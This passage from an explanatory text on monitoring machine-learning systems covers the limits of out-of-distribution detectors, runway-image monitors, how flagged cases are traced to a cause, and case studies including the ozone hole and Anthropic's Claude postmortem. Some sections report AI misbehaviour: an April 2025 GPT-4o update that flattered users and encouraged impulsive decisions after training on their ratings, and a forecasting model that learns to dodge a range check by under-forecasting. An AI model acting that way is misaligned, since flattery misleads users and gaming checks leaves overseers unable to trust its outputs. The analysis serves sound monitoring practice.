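Another objection is that OOD detectors model familiar data rather than known failures, so they can catch failures that nobody has listed. The MOOD results give this some support, although the best combination of monitors still missed about 61% of new failures. Several theorems describe what these detectors can and can't guarantee.

#### Every score has a blind spot

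Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no detector works against every kind of unfamiliar data. Let *P* be the distribution of familiar inputs. The detector reduces each input to a score, and it may use exact knowledge of *P*. The theorem assumes that an input drawn from *P* has a positive probability of getting a score that other inputs share. Then there is another distribution, *Q*, whose scores are distributed exactly as those of *P* are. The detector flags inputs from *Q* as often as inputs from *P*, so at any threshold its recall equals its false alarm rate, which is no better than guessing.

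Suppose temperature readings follow a normal distribution around 20 °C, and the detector scores each reading by its distance from 20. A fault changes every reading above 20 to one the same distance below 20, so 26 becomes 14 and 31 becomes 9, while readings below 20 stay the same. The fault doesn't change any reading's score, so no threshold on the score can reveal it.

The assumption is easy to meet, because almost any method that turns a photograph into a single number gives the same number to many different photographs. But the conclusion is only that some undetectable *Q* exists for each score, not that any real fault produces it. A different score may also detect that *Q* easily. In the example, a second thermometer would expose the fault within a few warm hours.

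The theorem also concerns decisions about one input at a time. Ten independent readings would all fall below 20 only about once in a thousand tries. Someone who looked at the readings together would therefore soon become suspicious, although a chart of the detector's scores would still look normal.

#### Failures that look like familiar data

Zhang and colleagues also considered unfamiliar inputs that have a positive probability of falling where familiar ones do. No test of single inputs can separate the two groups without error, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar data. (The proof overlooks an exception for unfamiliar inputs confined to a set that familiar data hit with probability zero, such as one exact value of a continuous quantity.) The stuck feed is an example. The city often has the same temperatures as last week's, so a detector that sees one reading at a time must either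 miss some of the stuck readings or flag some genuine mild hours.

The theorem shows only that the error isn't zero, so it could be tiny. If the two groups never overlap, a perfect model gives every unfamiliar input a probability of zero and every familiar input a higher value, so a detector based on likelihood makes no mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues think this is true of the image collections on which likelihood scores failed. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles, however many images they drew. The researchers therefore attribute the failures to errors in the generative models rather than accept the typical-set explanation, and they show that a model can produce good images and still make such errors. If they are right, better models would fix those cases, but not the stuck feed.

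#### What a detector has to know in advance

A detector also has to learn what is familiar from a limited number of examples. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) builds on an earlier analysis by Fang and colleagues (2022). In the paper's setting, a learner is given a list of possible situations, each with a distribution of familiar inputs and a distribution of unfamiliar ones, but isn't told which situation is real. It must produce a rule for telling the two kinds of input apart after seeing only familiar examples.

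Detection is learnable if the learner can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error rate, with a probability arbitrarily close to 100%. It is uniformly learnable if the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance for every situation on the list. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always finishes but needs a number of examples that depends on which situation is real.

According to Garov and Chaudhuri, Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. They found that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection still isn't uniformly learnable in general if the learner must pick its rule from a class of limited complexity, as measured by VC dimension. They also showed that detection is uniformly learnable if the two groups are a known distance apart and all inputs lie within a bounded region.

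Garov and Chaudhuri extended the negative result to non-uniform learning and to rules of any complexity. If the learner knows only that familiar inputs and failures don't overlap, any finite set of familiar examples fits infinitely many situations. A rule that accepts little beyond the examples will reject too many familiar inputs, while one that accepts more may accept the failures.

Under their bound, if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) in every situation. When α is 10%, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate of a rule that accepted everything.

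The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists within a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The counterexample uses very simple rules, each of which accepts all but a single number from 0 to 1.

Stronger assumptions give better results. The table shows when detection is learnable for every list of situations that satisfies the assumption.

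| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | no | no |
| They are more than a known distance apart | yes | only if the spread of familiar inputs has a known limit |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one group changes no faster than a known rate | yes | only if the spread of familiar inputs has a known limit |
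| They don't overlap, and familiar values of a single quantity fill an interval | yes | yes |
| They don't overlap, and familiar values of two or more quantities fill a convex region | no | no |
| The same, and the familiar data have a probability density | yes | no |

If unfamiliar inputs are known to always be more than 20 MW from any familiar one, the detector can store all its familiar examples and accept any input within 20 MW of one of them. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate.

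A convex region has no dents or holes. The natural rule for such a region is to accept everything inside the smallest convex shape around the examples. Suppose there are two quantities, and 99% of familiar points lie on the rim of a circle and the rest lie inside it. However many examples the detector has, the shape around them touches the rim only at those examples, so the detector will reject 99% of new familiar points. Requiring the familiar points to have a probability density rules out this concentration on the rim.

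For a single quantity, the smallest convex shape around the examples is the range from the smallest to the largest past value. The simplest range check is therefore a provably good detector, provided that correct values fill an interval and failures always fall outside it. In-range failures violate this condition.

Each positive result in the table depends on an assumption about the unfamiliar data, even if only that it doesn't overlap with the familiar data. A record of normal operation can't establish that the assumption is true. An engineer might have good reason to believe it, for instance because a unit error always multiplies the forecast by ten, but that reason comes from knowing how the system fails.

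Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful about their results, suggesting that detectors succeed on benchmarks because real data often have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. That is plausible for photographs of new objects, but it helps less with the problem Li and colleagues describe, in which the detector's features don't reflect the difference at all. The theorems also concern unfamiliar inputs, and a system can fail on familiar ones.

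### When familiar inputs get wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a model gets right its model scope. The scope depends on the particular model, so retraining can change it even if the training data stay the same.

In experiments from 2022, researchers asked how many errors a team would miss if it had a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. No such detector exists, but they could simulate one because they knew the source of each image. They paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of these sets showed new kinds of object, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar test images, and three were copies altered to fool the classifier. With two networks per collection, this made 54 tests.

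When the unfamiliar images showed new objects, the perfect detector missed a median of more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed a larger share when the images were altered, and it also raised many false alarms, because classifiers often get altered images right.

The brightness test on one network shows where these figures come from. The classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 55.2% of strongly brightened copies. With 1,000 images of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the ordinary images and 448 on the brightened ones. A detector that flags every brightened image and nothing else would catch 448 of the 511 errors, a recall of 88%. Its precision would be only 45%, because the classifier gets the other 552 brightened images right.

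If brightened images made up 1% of the input instead of half, the same perfect detector would catch only about 7% of the errors, because nearly all the errors would occur on ordinary images. Benchmarks with large shares of unfamiliar images can therefore make novelty look like a bigger source of error than it will be in use.

Guérin and colleagues also found that it's hard to say which images are unfamiliar. With a milder increase in brightness, the classifier still labelled 80.4% of images correctly. Whether to count these brighter images as out-of-distribution is a matter of choice, unlike whether the classifier labelled them correctly.

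Real monitors did worse than the simulated one on some of these tests. A simple version of the box monitor had an average recall of 75% for errors across the 54 tests. Mistakes in the reference data widen a box, just as they widen control limits. Leaving out the training images that the classifier had got wrong produced a small but consistent gain, with recall rising to 77% and precision staying at 68%.

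### Three monitors on a runway

If one kind of check misses a failure, another might catch it. Dario and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They built each of their three types of monitor as a range check:

- **Operating conditions.** The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. Here it included a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a roll of at most 10° either way, and limits on four other measures of position and attitude. Readings from other instruments, not the image, would show whether the aircraft was inside these limits.
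- **Training data.** The software measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flagged an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
- **Model behaviour.** A box monitor checked values from the layer just before the network's output against those from correct detections in training.

The researchers trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives results as percentages of all test images.

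| Checks in use | Wrong and flagged | Wrong but passed | Right but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Conditions and data | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| Conditions and behaviour | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Data and behaviour | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

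Together the checks caught 48% of the errors, while each one alone caught 20% to 23%. This seems to be a strong case for combining monitors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other.

The checks raised many false alarms, which weakens the evidence that they detect errors. Together, the three checks flagged 40.8% of the images, and flagging that many at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors. The check on operating conditions flagged 20.5% of images and caught 23% of errors, barely better than chance, and the check on training data did no better than that. Only the check on model behaviour did clearly better, flagging 10.6% of images and catching 20% of errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three checks, compared with 20.2% of all images.

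The checks' combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, which is offered as evidence that they complement each other. But the same would be true of checks that flagged images at random, because random flags would also overlap little.

These figures don't mean that limits on operating conditions are useless. The limits are meant to keep the system within the conditions its designers specified, and a network can give correct outputs outside those conditions by luck. The study also used deliberately simple monitors to illustrate a way of classifying monitors. Dario and colleagues say the checks make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

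#### A distortion that the limits didn't register

In another test, the researchers distorted the images in five ways, at three strengths each. The distortions did not change the position and attitude readings, so the check on operating conditions could not detect them, and the researchers tested only the other two checks.

The check on training data caught every error on images with random noise. But at the lowest noise strength, it flagged 99.8% of the images, including almost all of the 68% that the network got right. So many false alarms may be acceptable if noisy images are rare.

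Frosted blur, which makes a scene look as if seen through frosted glass, nearly doubled the share of wrong results at medium strength, from 20.2% to 38.6%. Yet the check on training data flagged 19.4% of these images, compared with 19.1% of undistorted ones. The blur probably changed brightness, saturation, entropy and edges too little to affect this check. Even with the check on model behaviour added, 71% of the errors passed at medium strength, compared with 25% at the highest strength.

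Across the 15 distortions, the share of errors that passed both checks ranged from 0% to 71%, even though the limits and the false alarm rate on ordinary images stayed the same. These measurements show the same situation as the example of the two cities with identical records.

#### Blind spots that checks share

On the images with medium frosted blur, each of the two checks missed about 85% of the errors. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss about 72%, close to the observed 71%. The combination did poorly because each check was weak, and there is no sign that both tended to miss the same images. More checks of the same quality would have caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

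Adding checks doesn't help when a failure leaves all the quantities they measure unchanged. Suppose the invented city installs three monitors like those for the runway. The stuck temperature feed reports mild weather, which is within the operating conditions, and mild weeks are common in the training data. The model's activations also look normal, because the model is responding correctly to the mild weather in its input. All three monitors pass the forecast because they all depend on the same feed, either directly or through the model.

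If 10% of failures are like this, no number of such monitors can bring recall above 90%. A team might not notice this limit if the known failures it tests on include none of that 10%. If three independent checks each catch 80% of those known failures, the team would calculate a combined recall of 99.2%, while the true figure is about 89%. A second temperature feed would remove this particular blind spot, but the team would need some idea of what might go wrong before it thought to install one.

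### A chatbot that pleased its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed a review that included several kinds of measurement. The review took place before release, so it wasn't a range check on live outputs, but it followed the same logic, in that OpenAI looked at a set of numbers and found them acceptable.

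Tests on fixed sets of questions covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it.

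Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy either. The company weighed good test results against the testers' vague unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

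The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem by weakening the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

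The episode supports the claim that a failure can occur while every monitored quantity looks acceptable. It supports the claim about knowledge less well, because the failure wasn't entirely new. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't measure sycophancy. Range checks can therefore also miss failures that somebody had foreseen.

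User approval was also a poor guide here because the update trained the model partly on users' ratings, and the test before release counted users' ratings too. The frosted blur doesn't have this problem. Training on ratings tends to raise them, whether through better answers or flattery, and a measure loses much of its value as a check once a system has been trained to do well on it. This is an inference from OpenAI's description, since the company published neither the ratings nor any limits that would have stopped the release.

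After the failure, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. Hands-on testing is more useful than a sycophancy test against new kinds of failure, because a person can object to something that nobody thought to measure.

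### What remains after repairs

The share of failures that pass the checks can also grow over time, even if the system and its checks are improving. Suppose a system produces 100 failures a month and its checks flag 60. Each month, the team fixes enough causes to halve the flagged failures. The other 40 continue because the team doesn't know about them, so after one month the share that passes rises from 40% to about 57%.

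| Months of repairs | Flagged failures | Unflagged failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 2 | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 40 | 16% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 40 | 9% |

The repairs are worth making, because total failures fall by 56% in four months. But the number of flags falls by 94%, so a team that judged the system by its flags would think it had improved far more than it had. The checks are no worse at detecting failures than before, but few of the failures they can detect remain.

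Real systems won't follow the table exactly. A repair sometimes removes unflagged failures with the same cause, users complain about others, and each new version of the system can bring new failures of both kinds. The trend holds only as long as the team fixes flagged failures faster than unflagged ones. The team could check whether the trend holds by auditing a random sample of unflagged outputs.

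The effect is stronger if the team trains the model to avoid flags instead of fixing what causes them. A forecasting model penalized for values above 830 MW can reduce the penalty by forecasting correctly, or by forecasting 820 MW whenever it would have forecast more. In a heat wave that pushes demand to 860 MW, the old model would forecast correctly and raise a false alarm, while the new one would forecast 820 MW, which is 40 MW too low but within the range.

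## How a flagged case is traced to its cause

During the July heat wave, the invented city's check flagged a forecast of 860 MW because it exceeded the limit of 830 MW. At first the engineers didn't know why the forecast was so high. A broken thermometer, a software fault or record demand could each have caused it, and each would need a different response.

Many teams may have no agreed way to tell such causes apart. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". One remark doesn't show how common the problem is, but other participants also saw a lack of guidance on responding to incidents, and one didn't know where to report bad behaviour by a model as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

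Engineers can trace a flagged case mostly the way they debug ordinary software. They save the evidence, reproduce the case, compare it with similar ones, narrow down the possible causes and test the one that remains.

### Saving the evidence

The software should save a record as soon as it raises a flag, because the model, the servers and the data feeds may all have changed by the time somebody investigates. For the heat-wave forecast, the record would contain:

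- the input exactly as the model received it, including the temperature reading of 38 °C
- the model's output before any correction
- the versions of the model and the check, with the limits then in force
- the settings the model ran with
- the serving route, meaning the machines and programs that handled the request

If the software clamps the forecast to 830 MW and saves only that number, nobody can later find out that the model had forecast 860.

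A chatbot needs a longer record because its input includes the earlier conversation, any hidden instructions from the company, and any documents or tool results that the software added. Its settings include how much randomness it uses to choose words.

The team also needs records of unflagged outputs to compare with the flagged ones. A service that produces a million outputs a day could keep every flagged output and a random sample of one in 1,000 of the rest.

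Collecting all this can be difficult. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to log what happens in systems spread over many machines. Logs may also contain personal data, which a company can't legally share without consent.

Investigators can destroy evidence by changing the system too early. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to investigate serious incidents without delay, and to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start, which under the amended Act will be 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

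### Repeating the case

The engineer then reruns the same version of the model on the saved input, with the same settings. The city's model has no random element, so it should return 860 MW every time. It does, which makes a temporary hardware fault unlikely.

In the unit error case, by contrast, rerunning the model would return 650 MW while the saved report has 6,500, so the fault must lie in the software between the model and the report.

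One rerun tells an engineer much less about a chatbot than about a system that always gives the same output for the same input, because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random. By the rule of three, an engineer needs about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs. Reruns on a different machine may never reproduce a fault that exists only on the original one. A case that doesn't repeat is therefore still unexplained, and the engineer shouldn't close it as a false alarm.

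### Similar cases, flagged and unflagged

Investigators who look only at flagged cases can mistake a feature that is also common in unflagged cases for a clue. The heat wave produced four flagged forecasts. If all four came from the same server, investigators might suspect that server even if it produces every forecast.

Suppose the engineer lists all the hours that month in which a weather station at the airport recorded more than 30 °C. There are 60:

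| Hours above 30 °C at the airport | Flagged? | Forecast correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes |
| 44 | no | yes |
| 12 | no | no |

The 44 correct forecasts suggest that the model works well in hot weather. The 12 wrong ones come from the two days when the temperature feed was stuck. If nobody has yet compared the forecasts with the meter readings, the city learns of an in-range failure by investigating a false alarm.

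The engineer finds those 12 hours only because she used the airport's temperatures. The stuck feed reported mild weather, so searching the model's own input for hot hours would have missed them.

### Sorting the possible causes

The engineer can now compare the evidence with each kind of cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | The heat-wave flag |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | a second source disagrees | the airport also recorded 38 °C |
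| Faulty check | the check has a wrong unit, formula or limit | the check worked as written, but its limits don't allow for such heat |
| Software or hardware fault | the result changes on a rerun or another machine | 860 MW every time |
| Model error | the input is sound but the answer is wrong | the meters recorded 860 MW |
| Changed world | new conditions persist | demand fell when the heat wave ended |
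| Attack | someone has altered or designed the input | the feed matches the airport's readings |
| Rare but correct output | the answer is right and the conditions are unusual | yes |

The flag was a false alarm on a rare but correct forecast. But the categories can overlap. An engineer could also call the limits faulty, because whoever set them didn't allow for such a hot afternoon. And if similar heat waves come every summer from now on, the same four flags will turn out to have been early signs of a changed world, though one month of data isn't enough to tell.

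Without the meters, the engineer would have had a harder time finding the cause. A sound input and a repeatable result rule out several causes, but they are equally consistent with a model error and a correct forecast.

### Narrowing down and confirming

When something really is wrong, comparing machines, versions and groups of users can show where to look. Suppose a chatbot runs on 20 servers with equal traffic, and 40 of its 50 flagged replies come from one server, where we would expect only two or three by chance.

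If a fault appeared after an update, engineers can find that update by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. With 64 updates, they first test the system as it was after the 32nd. If the fault is already there, it came from one of the first 32 updates, and otherwise from a later one. They then split the remaining updates the same way, and identify the update after six tests in total.

The search works only if each test gives a reliable result. If a faulty version fails in half of its runs, testing it once will miss the fault half the time, while testing it ten times will miss it only about once in a thousand. The search also assumes that a single update caused the failure, but OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

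The final step is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the effect stops. Here the suspected cause is a heat wave, so the engineer changes the temperature in the saved input. When she lowers it from 38 to 30 °C and leaves everything else alone, the model forecasts 770 MW. When she restores it, the forecast returns to 860 MW. The heat therefore explains the high forecast, which was correct because it matched the meter readings.

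Faults in live systems sometimes stop by themselves, so a fault that disappears after a repair might have disappeared anyway. Engineers can guard against this by removing the suspected cause for a random half of requests. If 2% of replies were corrupted and the suspicion is correct, 10,000 requests will produce about 100 corrupted replies in the unchanged half and none in the other. If the fault stopped by itself, corrupted replies would disappear from both halves.

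### Searching for subgroups automatically

When a team has many errors to trace, it can use software to look for the groups of outputs in which they are concentrated. The software calculates the error rate for outputs that share an attribute, such as a language, topic or server, and then for outputs that share several attributes.

The number of combinations grows quickly. If each output has 20 attributes with five possible values each, there are 100 possible groups of outputs that have one value in common, 4,750 with two in common and 142,500 with three.

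With so many groups, some will look bad by chance. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong and the team has correct answers for 250 outputs. A group defined by two attributes then contains ten of these outputs on average. If errors are scattered at random, a group of ten will include at least three about 1% of the time, so roughly 50 of the 4,750 groups would have error rates of 30% or more. The team should check each suspicious group on new data, where a real problem, unlike a chance result, will usually show up again.

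Early tools searched tables of data for groups of cases where a model made more errors. *Slice Finder*, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues published in 2019, started with groups defined by a single attribute and divided them further only where needed. It looked for large differences in error and used statistical tests to limit chance findings.

Photographs don't come with columns of attributes. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) converted each image into an embedding, clustered images with similar content and similar errors, and described each cluster in words. In tests where the problem groups were already known, it found just over a third of them.

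Newer tools also analyze conversations. Anthropic's Clio reports aggregated patterns in how people use the company's models, which reveals less about individual users than reading their conversations would. Rao and colleagues cite its developers' caution that Clio can't establish what a user intended and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems. Language models can also do some of the comparing, as OpenAI's did in the goblin investigation.

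After finding a group of cases with a high error rate, the engineer still has to find the cause. If a chatbot makes most of its mistakes on questions in Polish, the model may be bad at Polish, or one faulty server may handle most of the traffic from Poland. The engineer can tell which by sending the same questions through another server.

### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

The best-known story about a range check concerns the ozone hole over Antarctica. British scientists announced very low ozone levels there in May 1985, although a NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to the popular version, NASA had programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. The Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* repeats this version.

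The NASA scientists give a different account. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never threw readings away. It flagged any below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong, and nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before 1983. (One Dobson unit is equivalent to a 0.01 mm layer of pure ozone at standard temperature and pressure.) He blamed the popular story that the software discarded readings on a colleague's wrong answer in a television interview.

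*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives a technical reason for the limit. The software estimated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 units. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range.

Data processing was running about nine months late, so the readings from October 1983 didn't go through the software until the following June. (McPeters's letter gives July.) The number of flags then jumped, and the team began an investigation much like the city's.

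The scientists first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled this out. Readings from outside the polar region were normal, according to Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). The scientists then compared the satellite's readings with the only ground measurements they had, from the South Pole. The station there had reported about 300 units, while the satellite had reported less than 180.

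The station's readings were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, an error that researchers made public only in 1986. The British station at Halley Bay had correct readings but didn't send them to the international archive. One of its scientists, Jonathan Shanklin, had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data could confirm his low values, but the letter went to a centre that didn't run the satellite instruments.

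New readings from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's figures in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference to be held the next August, but the British paper came out first.

Not everyone accepts this account in full. A reader's comment on Schmidt's article quotes Joe Farman, who led the British team, as saying that the software flagged about 70% of that October's data but nobody was looking. Farman didn't work on the NASA team, and the NASA scientists had their reputation to defend. The best evidence is the conference summary, because the NASA team submitted it five months before the British paper appeared. It supports their claim to have found the low values independently, but not Bhartia and McPeters's claim that the team spotted the problem within hours.

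The ozone case is therefore poor evidence that range checks make people discard real discoveries. The check raised the right flags, but late processing and a faulty second source delayed the team. When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. A third source, such as Halley Bay, could have saved months.

Besides lowering the limit, the team created new profiles for low ozone by extending the trend between the profiles for 250 and 200 units. The new profiles had the wrong shape in part of the atmosphere, but later maps made with better profiles showed that the resulting errors were small.

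### Three faults in Claude at once

An investigation becomes much harder when several faults overlap. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers from the company's Claude models in early August 2025. At first, the company found it hard to distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent, and late that month the company opened an investigation and found three separate faults in the software that runs the models.

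On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected only 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so some people got many bad replies while others got none.

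Corrupted output began on 25 August, after the company misconfigured its TPUs, which are AI chips made by Google. The software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and programs could contain obvious errors.

**A sampling bug** also dates from 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had been hiding a deeper bug. The software found the candidates with a fast, approximate method that returned completely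 wrong results for some combinations of model and workload.

#### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic tested its models before each release and tried changes on small groups of users first. It says its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose the routing error lowered the accuracy of misrouted replies by 10 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points. On a test of 1,000 questions where the model normally scores 80%, chance moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, accuracy would have fallen by only 1.6 points. Tests that didn't go through the same servers as users' requests would have missed the routing error.

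Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

#### How the engineers isolated them

The company traced the corrupted output to the configuration change and reversed it on 2 September. Two days later it released a fix for the routing error, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. The postmortem gives little detail on how the engineers found either cause, but says that users' reports of specific changes and examples helped isolate the faults.

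The sampling bug was the hardest to trace because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the bug. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the software that prepares programs for TPUs.

Anthropic first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a sensible precaution. Whether the bug ever affected that model remains unknown.

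The overlap also weakened the usual test, which is to remove a suspected cause and see whether the effect stops. After the engineers fixed the corrupted output on 2 September, Sonnet 4's users still had reason to complain because the routing error continued. An investigator who expected a single cause could have concluded that the repair had failed.

Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. These tests can catch the corrupted output, but they would miss a misrouted reply in normal English. For the other faults, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

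### Where the goblins came from

The goblins in ChatGPT's replies came from a habit the models had learned in training, not a software fault, so OpenAI had to trace that habit through the training process.

When OpenAI first counted the words, after releasing GPT-5.1, "gremlin" had also become 52% more common, but the company wasn't alarmed. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, it investigated again and connected the habit to the "Nerdy" setting. A habit picked up from the internet should have spread more evenly across settings, so OpenAI looked at how it had trained the model for the "Nerdy" one.

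In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the score designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the replies that mentioned these creatures. A score unaffected by the creatures would have been higher for those replies in about half of the datasets. Comparing replies to the same task rules out the possibility that the difference arose because some tasks invite more talk of goblins.

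This didn't explain why the habit also appeared without the Nerdy setting, since the score applied only in that setting. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both, and concluded that the habit had spread. Replies that scored well could become examples for later training, which would teach the model to use the words more widely. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate, so a ban on animal words would have removed good examples.

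OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. This only weakly confirms the suspected cause, because two-thirds of the mentions came from that setting and would have disappeared with it whatever their cause. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence, because it never had the Nerdy setting but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. It started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase fits the idea that the habit had spread through the training data. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the suspect score, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

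The company has since removed the score and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, which it had already trained, it added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. This doesn't remove the cause, so the mentions can return if a user deletes the instruction.

### After the cause is known

A repair should remove the cause if possible. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround stopped one symptom but hid another bug for eight months. A team may still need a workaround while it looks for a better fix, but it should record the workaround as temporary and test what happens without it.

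The saved case can then become a regression test, which the team repeats for every new version to check that an old problem hasn't returned. For the stuck feed, the city could replay the two days of repeated readings and require an alert. Correct cases are useful too. For the heat-wave hour, the city could require each new model to forecast between 817 and 903 MW, which is within 5% of actual demand. A test for a fault that appears only in some runs has to be run many times.

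The team may also need a new check that compares the temperature feed with the airport's readings, because errors in the city's hot hours went unflagged. The obvious change for the heat-wave flag is to raise the upper limit, and the table compares three options.

| Upper limit | Correct forecast of 860 MW in the heat wave | Wrong forecast of 870 MW on a mild day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 830 MW | flagged | flagged |
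| Raise to 900 MW at all times | accepted | accepted |
| Allow 900 MW only when the airport records over 35 °C | accepted | flagged |

The conditional limit works best because it widens the range only in the conditions that justified the change. It has little downside here, though such exceptions can accumulate.

People who are tired of false alarms may widen a range before they know what caused a flag. If a broken thermometer had caused the forecast of 860 MW, a limit of 900 MW would have hidden the only sign of the fault. Repeated widening makes this worse, because a limit moved just past each flagged value has the same weakness as one set at the largest past value.

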